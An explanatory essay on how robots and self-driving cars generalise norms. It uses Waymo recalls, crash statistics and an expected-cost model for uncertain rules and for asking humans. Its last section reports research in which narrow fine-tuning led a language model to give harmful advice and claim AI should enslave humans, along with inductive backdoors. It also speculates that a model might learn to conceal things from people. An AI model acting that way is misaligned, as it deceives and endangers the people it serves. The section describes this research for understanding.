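Waymo issued two more recalls that month, each apparently covering its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eleven closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 9 November, none of which caused a collision or an injury.

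| What the cars did | Vehicles recalled | What Waymo did about it |
|---|---|---|
| Drove on while a school bus was still signalling (December 2025) | 3,067 | Updated the software before filing the recall |
| Entered freeway construction zones (June 2026) | Nearly 4,000 | Took corrective action, but similar incidents followed |
| Entered closed freeway lanes (November 2026) | 4,488 | Kept the cars off freeways while it works on a fix |
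| Failed to stay stopped for police hand signals (November 2026) | 4,488 | Updated the software before filing the recall |

In all four cases, something temporary overrode a standing rule. Drivers may normally use a freeway lane, but not when a crew has closed it, and may normally pass a slow car, but not a police car that is holding traffic back. The freeway incidents are weaker examples of overgeneralization than the school-bus fault, because only for the school-bus fault did Waymo identify the rule responsible. A car that missed a cone or misread a sign would behave the same way, and the fix would then be better perception rather than a narrower rule.

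### A good average and a bad exception

Waymo's overall safety record is much better than these incidents suggest. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports a company analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, in which Waymo's cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Waymo puts the difference at 841 crashes, which implies about 185 for its cars and 1,026 for human drivers over the same distance. An independent study covering about 50 million miles found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*.

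A crash rate does not measure how a car handles rare exceptions, however. None of the eleven closed-lane incidents would have raised it, because nobody was hit. A fleet can be safer than human drivers overall and still behave around a road crew in ways few people would. Similarly, a household robot can have a high average score for following norms but fail in the few situations where a mistake would be serious.

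### When to follow a rule that may not exist

How serious a mistake would be also affects whether a robot should act on an uncertain norm in the first place. Suppose a robot believes with probability p that a norm holds. Following the norm when it does not hold costs a, and ignoring it when it does hold costs b. The expected cost of following is (1 − p) × a, and the expected cost of ignoring is p × b. Following is cheaper when

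p > a / (a + b).

For example, a robot might notice that nobody enters a certain bedroom when the door is closed, and estimate a 40% chance (p = 0.4) that this is a rule of the house. With numbers invented for illustration, walking in against a real rule would do 4 units of harm, because it would annoy somebody. Staying out when there is no rule would do 1 unit of harm if the robot is only vacuuming, but 20 if it is bringing somebody their medicine.

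| | Vacuuming (a = 1, b = 4) | Bringing medicine (a = 20, b = 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Probability above which the robot should follow the rule | 0.20 | 0.83 |
| Expected cost of staying out | 0.6 | 12.0 |
| Expected cost of going in | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Better choice | Stay out | Go in |
| Most that a correct answer is worth | 0.6 | 1.6 |

The robot has the same evidence in both columns, but it should obey the supposed rule in one and disregard it in the other. Children readily treat a deliberate act as binding, so they would follow the rule in both cases unless they also weighed the downsides of obeying.

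The same formula applies to the school bus. Staying stopped without need delays the car by a few seconds, while driving past children could kill one of them. If the second outcome is a thousand times worse, a car should stay put whenever it estimates more than about a one in a thousand chance that the bus is still signalling. Wrongly applying the rule about not blocking priority vehicles endangers a child, while wrongly ignoring it delays a bus, so a car should be about 99.9% sure that the rule applies before driving on because of it. Waymo's fix is consistent with this, since the cars no longer put clearing the way above staying stopped for the bus.

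### What asking is worth

The last row of the table shows the largest loss a robot should accept to get a correct answer. A correct answer removes all the expected loss of the robot's best guess, which is 1.6 for the robot with the medicine. If asking causes a smaller loss than that, because the person is awake and nearby, the robot should ask.

This is a better guide to when to ask than fixed limits, such as the 0.25 and 0.75 in Zhang and colleagues' experiments. Suppose every question carries a penalty of 0.5. The vacuuming robot should ask when its confidence in the rule is between 0.125 and 0.5, and the robot with the medicine should ask when its confidence is between 0.125 and 0.975. When a mistake in either direction would be serious, even a fairly confident robot has reason to ask.

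Wrong answers reduce this value quickly. If the person answering is wrong one time in ten, the question about the medicine is worth 0.24 instead of 1.6. If they are wrong one time in five, the question is worth nothing, because even a "yes" would leave the robot 73% confident in the rule, below the 83% it needs to stay out.

A similar calculation shows what went wrong in Austin. If the car was 90% confident that the bus was signalling, and remote assistants are wrong once in a hundred answers, then after a "No" the probability that the bus was signalling would still be about 8%. That is far above the one in a thousand at which it becomes reasonable to drive on. A "No" would justify driving on only if assistants were wrong less than once in about 9,000 answers. With numbers like these, no single answer should have been enough for the car to go, so the question was useless at best. The car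 would have done better to keep watching the stop arms, and to ask a second person if the bus stayed so long that the wait became a problem.

Asking also becomes harder when a whole fleet does it at once. On a Saturday in December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dead signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a person to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. So many asked for confirmation at once that the replies fell behind, and waiting cars added to the congestion. Waymo paused its service in the area and then gave the whole fleet more information about power cuts so that they could cross more decisively.

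A queue can grow sharply when many cars ask questions at once. If 1,000 cars each ask one question an hour, at random moments, and each answer takes 30 seconds, about eight assistants will be busy at any time. If all 1,000 ask in the same minute, ten assistants will need 50 minutes to answer them. A household robot that asks its own family avoids this problem, because each family has only one robot to answer.

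### A thousand wrong robots or none

Copying one robot's lesson to the others has a similar effect on mistakes. Suppose 1,000 robots in different communities each see something that has a 40% chance of reflecting a real norm and adopt it as a rule. If the lessons are independent, about 600 robots will have a false norm, and almost always between 550 and 650. Now suppose all 1,000 robots work in the same community, and the manufacturer copies the rule one of them learned to the other 999. There is a 60% chance that all of them are wrong and a 40% chance that none are.

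The average is 600 wrong robots either way, so copying doesn't change the average harm if each mistake adds the same amount. Copying matters a great deal, though, when mistakes make one another worse. A city that can handle 700 stranded cars would almost always cope if the errors were independent, but would fail 60% of the time if they were shared.

Shared errors can therefore change which rule is best. One car that stops needlessly at a dark traffic light is a small nuisance, but hundreds block one another and ambulances. If the harm from a needless stop rises from 1 to 20 per car when they all stop together, the threshold for following the rule rises from 0.2 to 0.83, as it did for the robot with the medicine. At p = 0.4, stopping is right for a car acting alone but wrong for the whole fleet.

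A shared fault does not cause errors in every machine at once, though. All 3,067 cars in the school-bus recall had the faulty software, yet Waymo linked only 12 citations to it, because a car had to meet a stopped bus and then misjudge it. This limits the damage, but it also means a wrong rule can spread through the whole fleet before anyone notices it. Waymo had installed the August software across most of the fleet by mid-September, about a week before the first incident it traced to the fault. A cautious trial in one car out of twenty might not have helped much, since at Austin's rate of 1.5 violations a week it would have produced a violation about every 13 weeks.

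### Why a robot's error can also be cheaper

Whether a robot's mistake does more harm than a child's depends partly on the kind of mistake. A needless prohibition often does little harm, as when a robot never enters the study and some dust stays there. A needless permission may be far more serious, and the Waymo failures were mostly of this kind, with cars proceeding where they should have waited. The freeway pause is a very broad prohibition. It keeps cars out of thousands of open lanes to keep them out of a few closed ones, which delays passengers somewhat but protects the people who work on the road.

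Fleets also have ways of correcting errors that children lack. Engineers can test a rule in simulation before any car uses it, return to an earlier version of the software, and correct every car within days. Waymo took 56 days from the first incident it traced to the school-bus fault to the last update. A mother who steps in before her toddler has finished climbing onto the table is much faster, but she corrects only one child, while Waymo's correction reached 3,067 cars. In the example of the 1,000 robots, families would have to correct about 600 independently mistaken robots one by one, while a shared mistake would need only one correction.

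The value of this advantage depends on whether the engineers have found the cause. Waymo removed a conflict between two driving rules, but two months later a car passed a bus because a person had given it a wrong answer. The two failures had different causes but looked the same to the students on the pavement. A simulation will not reveal a cause that nobody thought to include, though the Austin district and Waymo later collected data together on school buses' light patterns, which should make such tests more realistic. Early failures also make people less patient with a robot that is still learning.

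A manufacturer also doesn't have to copy every rule to every robot. Every car should have the rule "Stay stopped while the stop arm is out", because the same law applies to all of them. "Keep out of the study" is a rule for one house, and a single correction doesn't establish how far it extends even there. Copying it to robots in other houses would mean guessing what those families want as well.

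### When narrow training changes a language model broadly

A manufacturer can correct a robot that runs on a language model by saving the correction as a sentence that the model reads before acting, or by fine-tuning the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. Fine-tuning can change much more of the model's behavior than the examples cover.

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant answering programming requests with insecure code without mentioning the flaws. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming. Its answers sometimes contained harmful advice or claimed that AI should enslave humans. On a set of questions chosen to elicit such answers, the fine-tuned model gave them about 20% of the time, while the original model never did.

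The effect disappeared when the users in the examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as a class on computer security. The code was equally flawed, but supplying it no longer implied ill will towards the user. The model had apparently generalised from what the behaviour implied about the assistant, not only from the code. The three-year-olds with the snail shell also responded to more than the movement they saw.

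*Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (Betley, Cocola and colleagues, 2025) later reported a stranger example with a much smaller training set. A model fine-tuned on 208 old-fashioned bird names often answered unrelated questions as if it were the nineteenth century, for instance by naming the telegraph as a recent invention.

Neither study shows that a single correction can do this. Both used hundreds or thousands of consistent examples, and in the experiments with insecure code, training on 500 distinct examples had a much weaker effect. The risk for household robots would arise if a company pooled similar corrections from many homes and used them to train the model that all its robots share. If 6,000 families told their robots to keep quiet about something in front of guests, the model might learn discretion, or it might learn to conceal things from people in general.

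A saved sentence can also be wrong, but a person can read it and delete it. To find unintended changes after fine-tuning, the company would have to test the model on subjects that none of the corrections mentioned. If it found one, it could go back to the earlier version.
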